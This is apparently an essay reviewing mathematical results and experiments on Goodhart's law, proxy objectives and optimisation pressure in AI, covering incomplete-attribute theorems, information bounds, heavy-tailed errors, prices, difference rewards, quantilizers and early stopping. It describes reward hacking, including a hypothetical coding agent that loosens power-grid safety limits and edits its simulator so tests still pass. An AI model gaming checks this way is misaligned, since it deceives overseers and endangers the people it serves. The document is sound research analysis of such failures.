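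The proof extends the earlier argument. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states with utility of at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can raise the score further by lowering an omitted attribute a little more and raising one that the proxy counts. The new state's score is too high for it to belong to the set, so its utility is below *u*. A robot that pushes the proxy to its limit must eventually exceed the set's highest score, and every feasible state above that score has utility below *u*.

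The happiness-and-beauty example meets the condition. When beauty could not fall below zero, the strong optimiser finished with a total of 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimiser would lower it that far to raise happiness by 0.07, to 4.32, and the total would be −5.68. With a floor at −100, the total would be about −95.7.

In this model, a narrow output channel amounts to a high floor, because the subsystem cannot push the omitted attributes below a certain level. The theorem is therefore compatible with nostalgebraist's remedy in the 2018 dispute, as long as the engineer knows where the floors are.

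Neth criticises the compactness condition as both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't imply that a proxy will do harm in the actual world, where the floors may be high. In the happiness-and-beauty example with floors at zero, someone who started from 2 of each was slightly better off after full optimisation. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a limit on how bad things can get. Proxies can fail in such cases too, as in the square-root example. Neth gives another example, which maps the sum of happiness and beauty into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The condition then fails, although the optimiser does the same thing as before.

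Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, at least one attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy then cannot reach a best state. *Actual Balance*, which is stronger, requires that some omitted attribute be above its floor now and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the present one. Together with the simpler theorem, this implies that a robot that finishes optimising the proxy leaves the person worse off than before it started.

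Actual Balance holds in the square-root example. When the third attribute is zero, the highest possible utility is 3.46, reached by splitting the 4 units evenly among the other three attributes. This is lower than the starting utility of 3.86.

Neth's conditions also assume less about the full objective, which helps if an agent's preferences are incomplete. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from worse to better, and the ordering can leave some pairs of states unranked.

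But Actual Balance assumes a good part of its conclusion. Anyone who accepts it already believes that no gain in the proxy could make up for losing the omitted attribute. The theorem adds that an unrestrained optimiser will drive that attribute to its floor, which has to mean the lowest level this subsystem can reach. Neth also notes that all these results are about the long run. They give no rate, so nobody can use them to predict when a given subsystem will go from helping to harming.

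### Holding the rest still, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are ways to avoid this failure. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute constant, so that a suitable proxy rises only when true utility rises. In the square-root example this prevents the harm, but it also prevents any benefit, because the first two attributes already share their one unit evenly and the robot can't take resources from anywhere else. Holding the omitted attributes constant is also hard when there are many and nobody has a full list.

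The other way is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This does not help if the robot might take any route, since it could severely reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The person can then guarantee nothing better than the starting state, which they keep by switching the robot off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can keep naming whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, and every short step is an improvement. In the square-root example, that means naming the first two attributes until the world reaches (1, 1, 1, 1) and then stopping. Combining both methods provably reaches the best possible state.

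Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, even though the proxy was used because measurement was difficult. The guarantee also requires that the robot not change the world faster than the person can react. A more capable robot will usually work faster, so this protection weakens as the robot improves.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about the full objective a proxy would have to contain before a very capable agent could safely maximise it, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell count attributes.

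Marklund and colleagues' model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true reward, *r\**, gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The agent doesn't know *r\** and instead receives a proxy reward, *r̂*, which the designer chooses before the agent learns anything about the environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives "consequentialist".

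One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because the grid shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The power company could easily forbid both changes once it knew about them, but there are too many other possibilities to forbid in advance.

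Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value*, *V*₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, *V̄*, is the expected true reward when a fully informed agent pursues a goal chosen without knowledge of the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the whole world to produce an arbitrary pattern. The paper considers cases where *V̄* is close to zero and *V*₀ is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, *V*†, set between the two.

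If the agent's expected true reward is to reach the threshold, then

*I*(*r\**; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(Bern(*V*†) ‖ Bern(*V̄* + *σ̄*/2)).

The symbols mean the following:

- *I*(*r\**; *r̂*) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. A designer who sends a message of fixed length needs at least this many bits.
- *p* is the highest *expected attainability* of any outcome. The attainability of an outcome is the greatest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, and the expectation averages this over the environments the agent might face.
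- *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case.
- Bern(*x*) is a biased coin that lands heads with probability *x*.
- KL(Bern(*a*) ‖ Bern(*b*)) measures how different two such coins are, and equals *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) bits.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the two factors multiply. In this version, each outcome belongs at random to one of 1/*p* menus. The real environment offers only one menu, and the designer doesn't know which one when writing the proxy, so the proxy has to rank outcomes sensibly on all of them. The KL factor is the number of bits needed per menu to make the top-ranked outcome good much more often than chance would.

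Suppose the threshold *V*† is 0.5, *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.01, and the highest attainability is one in a million. The KL factor is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. With a million menus, the designer needs at least 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, which is roughly the plain text of a short novel. That amount is feasible, but it may not be enough.

Marklund and colleagues consider far larger amounts. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, and that the total is therefore "prohibitive". The following figures show what would be needed to reach such amounts, with the threshold still at 0.5.

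| *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 | Highest expected attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 10<sup>−30</sup> | one in a million | 6.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | one in 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | one million terabytes |

Making safe outcomes rarer has little effect on the bound, which depends only on the logarithm of their rarity. The bound counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full, which may well take terabytes. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes fewer than seven bits. By Marklund and colleagues' approximation, it takes a terabyte only when about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe.

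### Whether the assumptions fit

Marklund and colleagues could reply that safe outcomes are that rare. An outcome in their model is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Almost all conceivable records are meaningless noise, just as almost all random arrangements of pixels show no recognizable image. And no agent could bring about one exact record with more than a negligible probability.

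This defence conflicts with the theorem's assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other, even if the two records differ by a single keystroke. But real preferences usually apply to many similar outcomes. Someone who wants bedrooms in a house wants them in millions of slightly different houses, and can express that preference in one short sentence. Dividing outcomes more finely lowers the attainability of each one, but also makes their independence less plausible.

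Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second theorem for it. They sort outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but *p* now refers to the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this may not help much, because a group may be no more attainable than a single outcome. Their example is a special case in which each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

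That special case leaves out chance. Suppose every record includes the results of 100 coin tosses that the agent can't influence and the designer doesn't care about. No policy can produce a particular record with a probability above 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>. But a policy may be certain to produce one of the records that differ only in the tosses, which would reduce the multiplier from at least 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. So the size of the bound depends heavily on how well the designer's preferences generalise, which neither theorem establishes for a real system.

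The assumption that the designer settles the proxy in advance may matter even more. In the version with menus, the designer has to prepare for a million menus because the agent can't report which one is on offer. If it could, the designer would need to rank only that menu, which would take about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could give feedback during the work, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn the designer's wishes from the environment. Similarly, a carpenter who finds that the stairs would block a door can ask the owner. For this to work, the agent has to report the menu honestly, and the designer has to recognise a good outcome on seeing it.

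The agent in the theorem also knows its environment perfectly and always finds the best policy for its proxy, which no real system does. Marklund and colleagues add that current AI systems usually stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximise anything when in use, so it is an open question whether these systems behave like that agent.

### Just enough optimisation

Under the same model, a poor proxy can still be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law".

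The agent chooses among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It may favour some of these over others, but is penalised for straying from an even mixture of them. It maximises *λ* times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL distance from that mixture, where *λ* represents optimisation pressure. When *λ* is zero, the agent sticks to the mixture and gets the contemporary value. As *λ* grows, the proxy reward counts for more relative to the penalty.

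The theorem shows that, however few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive *λ* for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others, because if they were all equally good, even perfect information would not help.

Suppose there are 1,000 policies that look equally good in advance. One of them exploits a loophole, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of −1. Another 499 do a decent job, with a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.6. The remaining 500 achieve less, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4. Under the penalty, each policy gets a weight of exp(*λ* × proxy reward).

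| Optimisation pressure *λ* | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.53 |
| 12 | −0.11 |
| 20 | −0.96 |

A little optimization pressure moves the agent away from the weaker policies, and the loophole is too rare to matter much. But under strong pressure, the agent chooses the loophole almost every time.

The theorem guarantees that a useful level of pressure exists but doesn't show how to find it, and the improvement may be tiny. In the example, the best result is only slightly better than doing nothing, while the worst is a disaster. Developers already limit the pressure when they keep a model close to an earlier version or stop its training early. Marklund and colleagues describe both as ways of constraining capability, and note that they also limit how much good the system can do.

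### Errors with thick tails

Other proofs concern the regressional case, in which the proxy *M* is the goal *G* plus an error and the optimiser keeps only the candidates with the highest *M*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result of this selection depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how often extremely large errors occur.

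If the goal *G* and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top-scoring candidates fades to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. Under a *power law*, huge errors are much more common, and the correlation can become negative. This is because candidates with a low *G* can only reach the top through an enormous error, and a power-law error that large tends to be far larger than it needed to be. The very highest scores therefore tend to go to worse candidates.

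If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 before selection and the errors are normal, the proxy remains a useful guide until the optimiser is selecting roughly the best one in 50 billion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with power-law errors and the same correlation, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely in that case, they would want a correlation of 0.99995.

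In the example with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, stricter selection first raises the average goal value, then lowers it back to the average of candidates picked at random. Extreme selection is therefore "counterproductive" only compared with moderate selection, and does no worse than chance.

Selecting on a proxy can do much worse than chance if the proxy's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same spread at every level of the goal, so the proxy looks equally reliable everywhere, but the error has a thicker tail for worse outcomes. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

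El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose designers underestimate how quickly users get attached to what they have already seen. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy score got 986 on the true goal, less than 2% of the best version's 56,539. The two researchers don't regard this toy simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that an ordinary-looking mistake about users can be enough to make the version that maximizes the proxy do badly on the true goal.

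Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and sort the possible results according to what happens as selection gets ever stricter:

- With **no Goodhart** effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal goes to its maximum.
- In the **benign** case, the correlation among top scorers vanishes, but the goal still goes to its maximum.
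- In the **weak** case, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In the **strong** case, the expected goal goes to its minimum.

By these definitions, the evenly spread goal with a power-law error is a weak case, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called it strong.

Which case applies depends largely on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the result is benign, whether or not the two are correlated. The condition about variation is necessary. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, then by Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula the expected goal falls by about a quarter of a unit for each unit that the selection threshold rises. The error varies so much more than the goal that a high score mostly indicates a large error, which tends to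 come with a low value of the goal.

In their strong case, the goal has a thin tail, the error has a thick one, and large errors occur with low values of the goal. The expected goal then shrinks towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it shrinks faster when the tail of the error is thinner. If the selection threshold is ten times the smallest possible error, the expected goal is around 1/100 with one of the thicker tails they allow and around 1/10,000 with a thinner one. The result therefore depends on which candidates have huge errors as well as on how common those errors are.

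In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from these results that developers can't know in advance where optimisation starts to do harm. A trained model never maximises its objective exactly, because its size, data and training time are limited, and the objective is itself only a proxy for what the developer wants. So there is always some error, and nobody can work out its tail, because that would require a formula for the developer's goal, which nobody can write down. They call for a principled limit on how hard anyone optimises general-purpose AI systems, for instance by stopping training early or restricting model size.

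The point about ignorance is convincing. Maier and colleagues go further and treat the strong case as a plausible default, arguing that errors can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves open. This is a good reason to worry, but the theorems cover only a few families of distributions, and an unknown tail may not be thick. The proposed limit is also hard to set, because it requires a safety margin before a point that nobody can locate.

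### Where intelligence enters the proofs

These papers all assume a gap between the proxy and the full objective, whether as missing attributes, a limited number of bits or an error term. None proves that the gap must exist, so the proofs give no independent support for Manheim's premise.

In these models, harm can grow with capability while the proxy stays the same. Marklund and colleagues stress that random or simple behaviour is safe under their conditions, and that the danger comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". If Manheim's phrase "really smart or really dumb" means that the gap does equal harm at every level of intelligence, his claim does not hold in these models.

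But the agents in these models use intelligence only to search for outcomes that score well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot is connected to the person's utility only through the proxy. Marklund and colleagues' agent learns everything about its environment, which presumably includes the designer, but isn't allowed to use any of that knowledge to improve the proxy. A carpenter under the same rules would understand that the owner needs to get into the bedroom, but would still block the door if that made the stairs better.

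## Proofs that a partial objective can suffice

In the square-root example, the robot takes resources from the two attributes its proxy leaves out because doing so never lowers its score. Suppose the person subtracts 0.5 from that score for every unit the robot uses. Putting *x* units into an attribute then adds √*x* − 0.5*x* to the score, which is largest at *x* = 1. So the robot raises each of its two attributes from 0.5 to 1 and stops. If it takes equally from the other two, the world ends in the best possible state. The robot still doesn't know that those two attributes exist, and a more thorough search would only bring *x* closer to 1.

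The earlier theorems don't rule this out, because their proxies don't penalize resource use. But somebody has to set the right penalty. With a penalty of 0.4, the robot puts about 1.56 units into each of its attributes, and true utility ends at 3.82, slightly below its starting value of 3.86. With a penalty below about 0.35, the robot takes all the resources.

### Prices for a shared resource

A price can also coordinate parts of a system that compete for the same resource. Suppose two parts share 10 units of computing time. The first gets a value of 20*x* − *x*² from *x* units, the second gets 12*x* − *x*², and the full objective is the sum of the two values. Neither part has access to the other's function, and a coordinator with access to neither function announces a price of 6 per unit. The first part maximises 20*x* − *x*² − 6*x* and chooses 7 units, while the second maximises 12*x* −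 *x*² − 6*x* and chooses 3. The total value is 91 + 27 = 118, compared with 75 + 35 = 110 for an even split.

No other split of the 10 units has a higher total value. At a price of 6 per unit, the first part's value minus its payment is at most 49, and the second's is at most 9. The two payments add up to 60 for any split, so the total value can't exceed 49 + 9 + 60 = 118.

The coordinator can find the price by trial and error. It starts with any price, collects each part's request, and raises the price if the requests exceed the supply or lowers it if they fall short. At a price of *p*, the two parts request 16 − *p* units in total. If the coordinator starts at zero and adds half of the excess each time, the price goes from 0 to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, halving its distance from 6 at every step. The step size matters because adding twice the excess would make the price alternate between 0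 and 12 forever.

In the Stanford lecture slides *Decomposition Methods*, Boyd calls this dual decomposition. He points out that every price the coordinator tries, even a wrong one, gives an upper limit on the value of any split. At a price of 3, the parts' net gains are 72.25 and 20.25, so no split can be worth more than 72.25 + 20.25 + 30 = 122.5. The coordinator therefore knows roughly how much more it could gain.

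The coordinator could also hand out amounts instead of prices, and ask each part what a little more would be worth. At the even split, a little more is worth 10 per unit to the first part and 2 per unit to the second, so the coordinator moves units to the first part until the value is 6 for both. This method never hands out more than is available. *Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) explains that engineers first divided problems this way because the problems were too large to solve whole. A newer reason is that the methods provide simple protocols for coordinating subsystems, and engineers may prefer them for this reason even when they are slower.

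Each part's proxy omits everything about the other part except the value to that other part of an extra unit, which is enough for the choice being made. The specification gap remains, but it doesn't change what either part does.

### When no price works

The argument above assumed that the requests add up to 10 at some price. Convexity guarantees that such a price exists. Engineers usually state this condition in terms of costs, but for values it means that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before.

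Now let the first part's value be *x*², so that each extra unit is worth more than the last, as with a calculation that is of little use until it is nearly finished. The second part keeps its old function. The best split gives all 10 units to the first part, for a total of 100, but no price produces this split. At any price up to 10, taking all 10 units is optimal for the first part, but the second part would still take at least one. Above 10, the first part would take nothing, and the second part would not drop out until the price reached 12.

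If every extra unit is worth the same to a part, the right price exists but doesn't determine every part's choice. Suppose two parts share 10 units, one values them at 5 each and the other at 3 each, and neither can use more than 8. At a price of 3, the first part takes 8 and the second does equally well with any amount from 0 to 8, so somebody has to tell it to take the remaining 2. Boyd warns that prices can converge without the parts' choices ever matching, and that strict convexity (each extra unit worth strictly less) prevents this.

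*Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (Dantzig and Wolfe, 1960) gives a method for solving problems of this kind. A coordinator sends out prices, and the manager of each part replies with the best plan at those prices. The coordinator then works out the best mixture of all the plans received so far, which yields new prices, and the process ends after a finite number of rounds. In the example, the coordinator would blend one quarter of "take 8" with three quarters of "take none". The method therefore uses more than prices, because the coordinator makes the final decision itself. Dantzig and Wolfe thought it gave a certain rationale for decentralised decisions within firms. But a later article, *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, shows that in many cases no prices would lead a company's divisions, deciding independently, to what is best for the company.

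### Paying a part for the difference it makes

Prices also work only if each part treats them as fixed. If the first part in the original example knows how the second will respond, it does best by requesting only about 4.67 units, which lowers the price to 1.33. Its gain after paying rises from 49 to 65.3, but the total value falls to 107.1, which is worse than the even split. An engineer who writes both parts can program them to accept the price. But a part produced by an automated search might learn to request less in order to lower the price. Learning this would take some intelligence, so in this case a more intelligent part does more harm with the same incomplete goal.

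A *difference reward*, developed by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, removes this incentive. Each part receives the whole system's score minus the score the system would have had without that part. Without the first part, the second would use 6 units and produce a value of 36. The first part therefore receives 118 − 36 = 82 if it takes 7 units, but only 107.1 − 36 = 71.1 if it holds back.

The general argument takes one line of algebra. Let *G*(*a*) be the score of the whole when the part does *a* and everything else stays fixed, and let *G*₀ be the score without the part. The part's reward is *G*(*a*) − *G*₀. If it switches to another action *b*, its reward changes by

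[*G*(*b*) − *G*₀] − [*G*(*a*) − *G*₀] = *G*(*b*) − *G*(*a*),

which is exactly the change in the score of the whole. The part can't raise its own reward without raising the whole's score, however hard it searches.

Since *G*₀ cancels, giving every part the full score would create the same incentive, but subtracting *G*₀ has other benefits. A part that learns by trial and error can't easily tell what it contributed to a score that a thousand other parts also affect, and the subtraction removes much of that noise. When the parts are people, it also saves money. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) describes a scheme that pays each person the total value everyone else gets, so that each person's income equals the value of the whole. With two people, this costs as much as the whole is worth, which is 118 in the example. The organiser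 can recover the cost by charging each person a fee equal to what the others could have achieved alone. The fees here are 36 and 100, so the organiser collects a net 18 instead of paying 118.

The part doesn't need to know the full objective, but somebody else must be able to score the actual outcome and estimate *G*₀, the score without the part. If the estimate of *G*₀ is too high by 50, the part receives 50 less whatever it does, so its incentives don't change. An error in scoring the actual outcome can change those incentives, because the part will pursue whatever the score rewards.

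The estimate causes trouble if the part can influence it. Suppose a system is worth 100 with a part and 90 without it, so the part's reward is 10. If the part makes other parts depend on it, say by keeping the only copy of their data, the system may be worth 99 with it and 40 without it. The part's reward then rises to 59, although the system is worth less. The algebra excludes this case by assuming that everything else stays fixed. That assumption is safe for a part with a narrow output channel but doubtful for one that can affect its neighbours.

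A difference reward would solve the stair-builder's problem in principle. It equals the value of the house with the proposed stairs minus the value of the house without them, so the magnificent staircase would score badly. But someone would have to assess a whole house for every staircase the stair-builder tries. In aircraft and spacecraft design, where teams also work to local objectives, each assessment may be expensive. The stair-builder would also still gain by fooling the assessor.

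### How long the message has to be

The price of 6 is a very short message. Nisan and Segal asked how short a message can be in general, when the agents are honest and the only difficulty is that each knows just its own values.

In Nisan and Segal's main case, two agents divide *L* items that can't be split, and the items may interact in any way. A left shoe, for example, may be worthless without the right one. Each agent can therefore have a separate value for each of the 2<sup>*L*</sup> − 1 possible bundles. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that finds the best division also has to reveal prices at which each agent would choose its share of that division. In the worst case this takes a separate price for every bundle, which means 7 prices for three items and more than a billion for thirty.

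The proof uses situations in which every division is equally good. For any values *v* the first agent might have, the second agent can be given matching values, so that each bundle is worth to the second exactly what the first would lose by giving it up. Suppose one message could confirm the same division both when the first agent has values *v* and when it has values *w*, with the second agent's values matching in each case. Each agent checks the message only against its own values, so the message would also pass if the first agent had *v* and the second had the match for *w*. The confirmed division would then be best only if it gave the first agent the bundle for which *v* exceeds *w* by the most. If the first agent instead had *w* and the second had the match for *v*, the same bundle would have to be the one for which *w* exceeds *v* by the most. Both can be true only if the difference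 between *v* and *w* is the same for every bundle, and since an empty bundle is worth nothing, *v* and *w* must be identical. Every possible set of values therefore needs its own message, and the messages must carry as much information as a full description of one agent's values.

Accepting a less than optimal allocation may not reduce the communication required. With two agents, giving everything to whoever values the full set more always achieves at least half of the best total. But to guarantee more than half with 40 items, the agents must in the worst case exchange about 16 gigabytes, which Nisan and Segal convert into 164 years of continuous typing. They also found probability distributions for which the average message is exponentially long, but they don't claim that those distributions are realistic.

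Messages can be far shorter if the agents' values are known in advance to have some structure. These are the figures for two agents and 40 items.

| What is known about the values | Numbers needed to confirm the best division |
|---|---|
| Nothing, items may interact freely | at least 1.1 trillion |
| Each item adds less value the more an agent already has | at least 138 billion |
| Items are substitutes, in a strict technical sense | 40, one price per item |
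| Items are identical, so only their number matters | at least 40 |

In some of these cases, an approximate optimum takes far fewer numbers than an exact one. If each item adds less value the more an agent already has, the agents can go through the items in order and give each one to whoever would gain more from it. This takes only 80 numbers and achieves at least half of the best total. For a single resource that can be divided arbitrarily finely, one price is enough if both agents' values have the form 20*x* − *x*². If one agent's extra units become more valuable, as in the *x*² example, no finite list of numbers is enough in general to find the exact optimum. A close approximation usually takes only a few.

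Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, extended the result beyond maximising total value. For a large class of goals, confirming that an option is acceptable takes the least information when each agent is given a set of permitted options in which that option is its favourite. Prices are one way to define such a set. An engineer who restricts what a part may do also defines one, and has to communicate the restriction.

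Making the agents more intelligent doesn't shorten these messages, because the theorems count the information exchanged and put no limit on the agents' reasoning. Prior knowledge does shorten them, as with the carpenter, but Nisan and Segal's agents start out knowing nothing about each other.

### Working with a flawed proxy

Prices and difference rewards need a correct score for the whole system. Often the agent has only an imperfect proxy, which raises the question of how much it must know about the proxy's error.

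For regressional error, calculating the Bayes estimate requires knowing how widely the goal and the error vary. If both are normally distributed around zero with variances *g* and *e*, the best estimate of the goal is the reading multiplied by *g*/(*g* + *e*). This preserves the order of the readings when every option has the same error variance, but can change it when some readings are more reliable than others. With *g* = 1, a reading of 3 with an error variance of 3 gives an estimate of 0.75, while a reading of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 gives 1.6. The agent should therefore choose the second option, even though its reading is lower.

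In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the reading is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. This is an unusually favourable case because the Bayes estimate removes almost all of the error, but the benefit still depends on the number of options. With two options, choosing by raw reading gives an average goal value of 0.28, and choosing by Bayes estimate gives 0.56. With 100 options, the averages are about 2.2 and 2.5. Choosing by raw reading does nearly as well there because it picks the best of the roughly 50 options whose error is positive.

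If the agent is wrong about what is possible, the correction fails. If some options are really worth about 20, a reading of 10.4 could mean a value of 20.4 instead of 0.4. Demski and Garrabrant add that a strong search makes this worse because it produces proposals that look good under the assumptions the agent uses to judge them.

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *f* of a trusted distribution, requires less knowledge. The agent needs the limit *c* on the proxy's average error, but not a list of the bad options. Among the thousand policies that illustrated the Goldilocks theorem, the proxy overrates only the loophole, by 2, so the average overestimate is 0.002.

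| Policies kept | Limit on the expected overestimate (*c*/*f*) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Top 500 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| Top 100 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Top 10 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Top 1 | 2 | −1.00 |

An agent that can tolerate an expected overestimate of *r* can set *f* to *c*/*r*. With *r* = 0.02, it would keep the top 100 policies and do nearly as well as possible. But the guarantee covers only a single choice. A quantilizer that keeps the top 500 policies has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the loophole on each choice, but over 1,000 independent choices it has about an 86% chance of hitting it at least once. For a subsystem that acts all day, *c* has to be very small.

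The LessWrong post *All I know is Goodhart* argues that it helps an agent even to know only that its proxy is bad at the extremes. The post treats the true goal as the proxy plus an unknown difference. If the difference is as likely to point one way as the other, it averages out and the agent maximises the proxy. But if the agent also learns that maximising the proxy would be worse than following some default policy, it can rule out many of the possible differences. Those that remain no longer average out, so the agent should do something other than maximise the proxy. The effect is stronger for powerful agents because they can push the proxy higher, so the difference has to be larger to outweigh it.

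A commenter replied that the agent may find another policy with a very high proxy score that is bad in some unrelated way. Another commenter gave an example in which the full objective is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *x*, and resources limit *x* + *y* to 20. Starting from *x* = 2 and *y* = 10, the full objective rises from 22 to 30 as *x* grows to 10, then falls to 20 as *x* displaces *y* entirely. An agent that knows only that the proxy eventually fails can't work out that it should stop at 10. If the resources had been fully used from the start, it shouldn't have increased *x* at all, and if they were unlimited, it should never stop. The right stopping point depends on the full objective and the resource limits, and the agent can't get either from the proxy.

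### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out how much information is enough to stop optimizing safely in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through it.

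Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between that direction and the direction of the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to turn and move along it. After the turn, the true reward may fall even though the proxy reward is still rising.

The agent needs an upper limit *θ* on the angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction. It should stop training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin *θ* times the rate of an unobstructed step. If *θ* is 30 degrees, sin *θ* is 0.5, so training stops once a step earns less than half the unobstructed rate. At that point the path has turned more than 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction. The true direction could be 30 degrees from the proxy's on the other side. It would then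 be more than 90 degrees from the path, and the true reward would be falling.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial environments such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as *any* true reward within the angle might fall, even though most of them would go on rising.

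If the real angle is larger than *θ*, the guarantee fails and the worst case is as bad as unrestrained optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge the true reward directly, which can be expensive but doesn't require anyone to write down the full objective. They also propose that a system could gather more information about the true reward when it reaches the stopping point, much as the carpenter asks the owner before blocking a door. This might recover some of the lost reward.

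### Where the guarantees end

Manheim's condition for correcting regressional error was that the goal be well defined. Prices and difference rewards have a similar but weaker requirement. Someone must be able to tell how well the whole has turned out, even if nobody writes the full objective down. In the computing-time example, the two parts can do this together, because each knows what its own units are worth and the full objective is the sum of those values. If the agent also cared about the heat that the two parts produce together, neither part would count it, and the price would lead them to maximize a total that leaves it out. Quantilizers and early stopping can work with just a limit on the proxy's error, but someone must have seen enough of the full objective to know that limit.

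The parts' effects on each other must also fit into a short message. If stairs affect the rest of a house only by taking up floor space, one price per square metre is enough. If they also affect the light, the noise and the escape route in a fire, and these effects depend on one another, the list of prices grows towards Nisan and Segal's worst case. The house-builder may then find it easier to inspect each staircase.

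Engineers have some control over the length of the message, because they can divide a system in ways that leave few interactions between its parts. This supports nostalgebraist's view that one can often handle the problem case by case. Engineers have much less control over whether anyone can judge the whole. If a café's program can't taste the burgers, for example, dividing the work differently won't help.

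## Experiments that vary capability or optimisation pressure

In the theorems, a flawed proxy can help under light optimisation but do harm under heavy optimisation, and Marklund and colleagues attribute the harm to competence. Researchers can test this by giving the same flawed proxy to optimisers of different strength and scoring the results with a measure closer to the full objective. Several groups have done so since 2022, and their results don't all agree, partly because there are several ways to make an optimiser stronger.

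### Stronger agents in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a "true" reward for each task and gave the agents flawed versions of it, using nine such proxies across the four tasks. Four proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, four replaced the intended quantity with a related one, and one covered only part of the road.

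Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward fell suddenly at some size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. They call these sudden shifts *phase transitions*.

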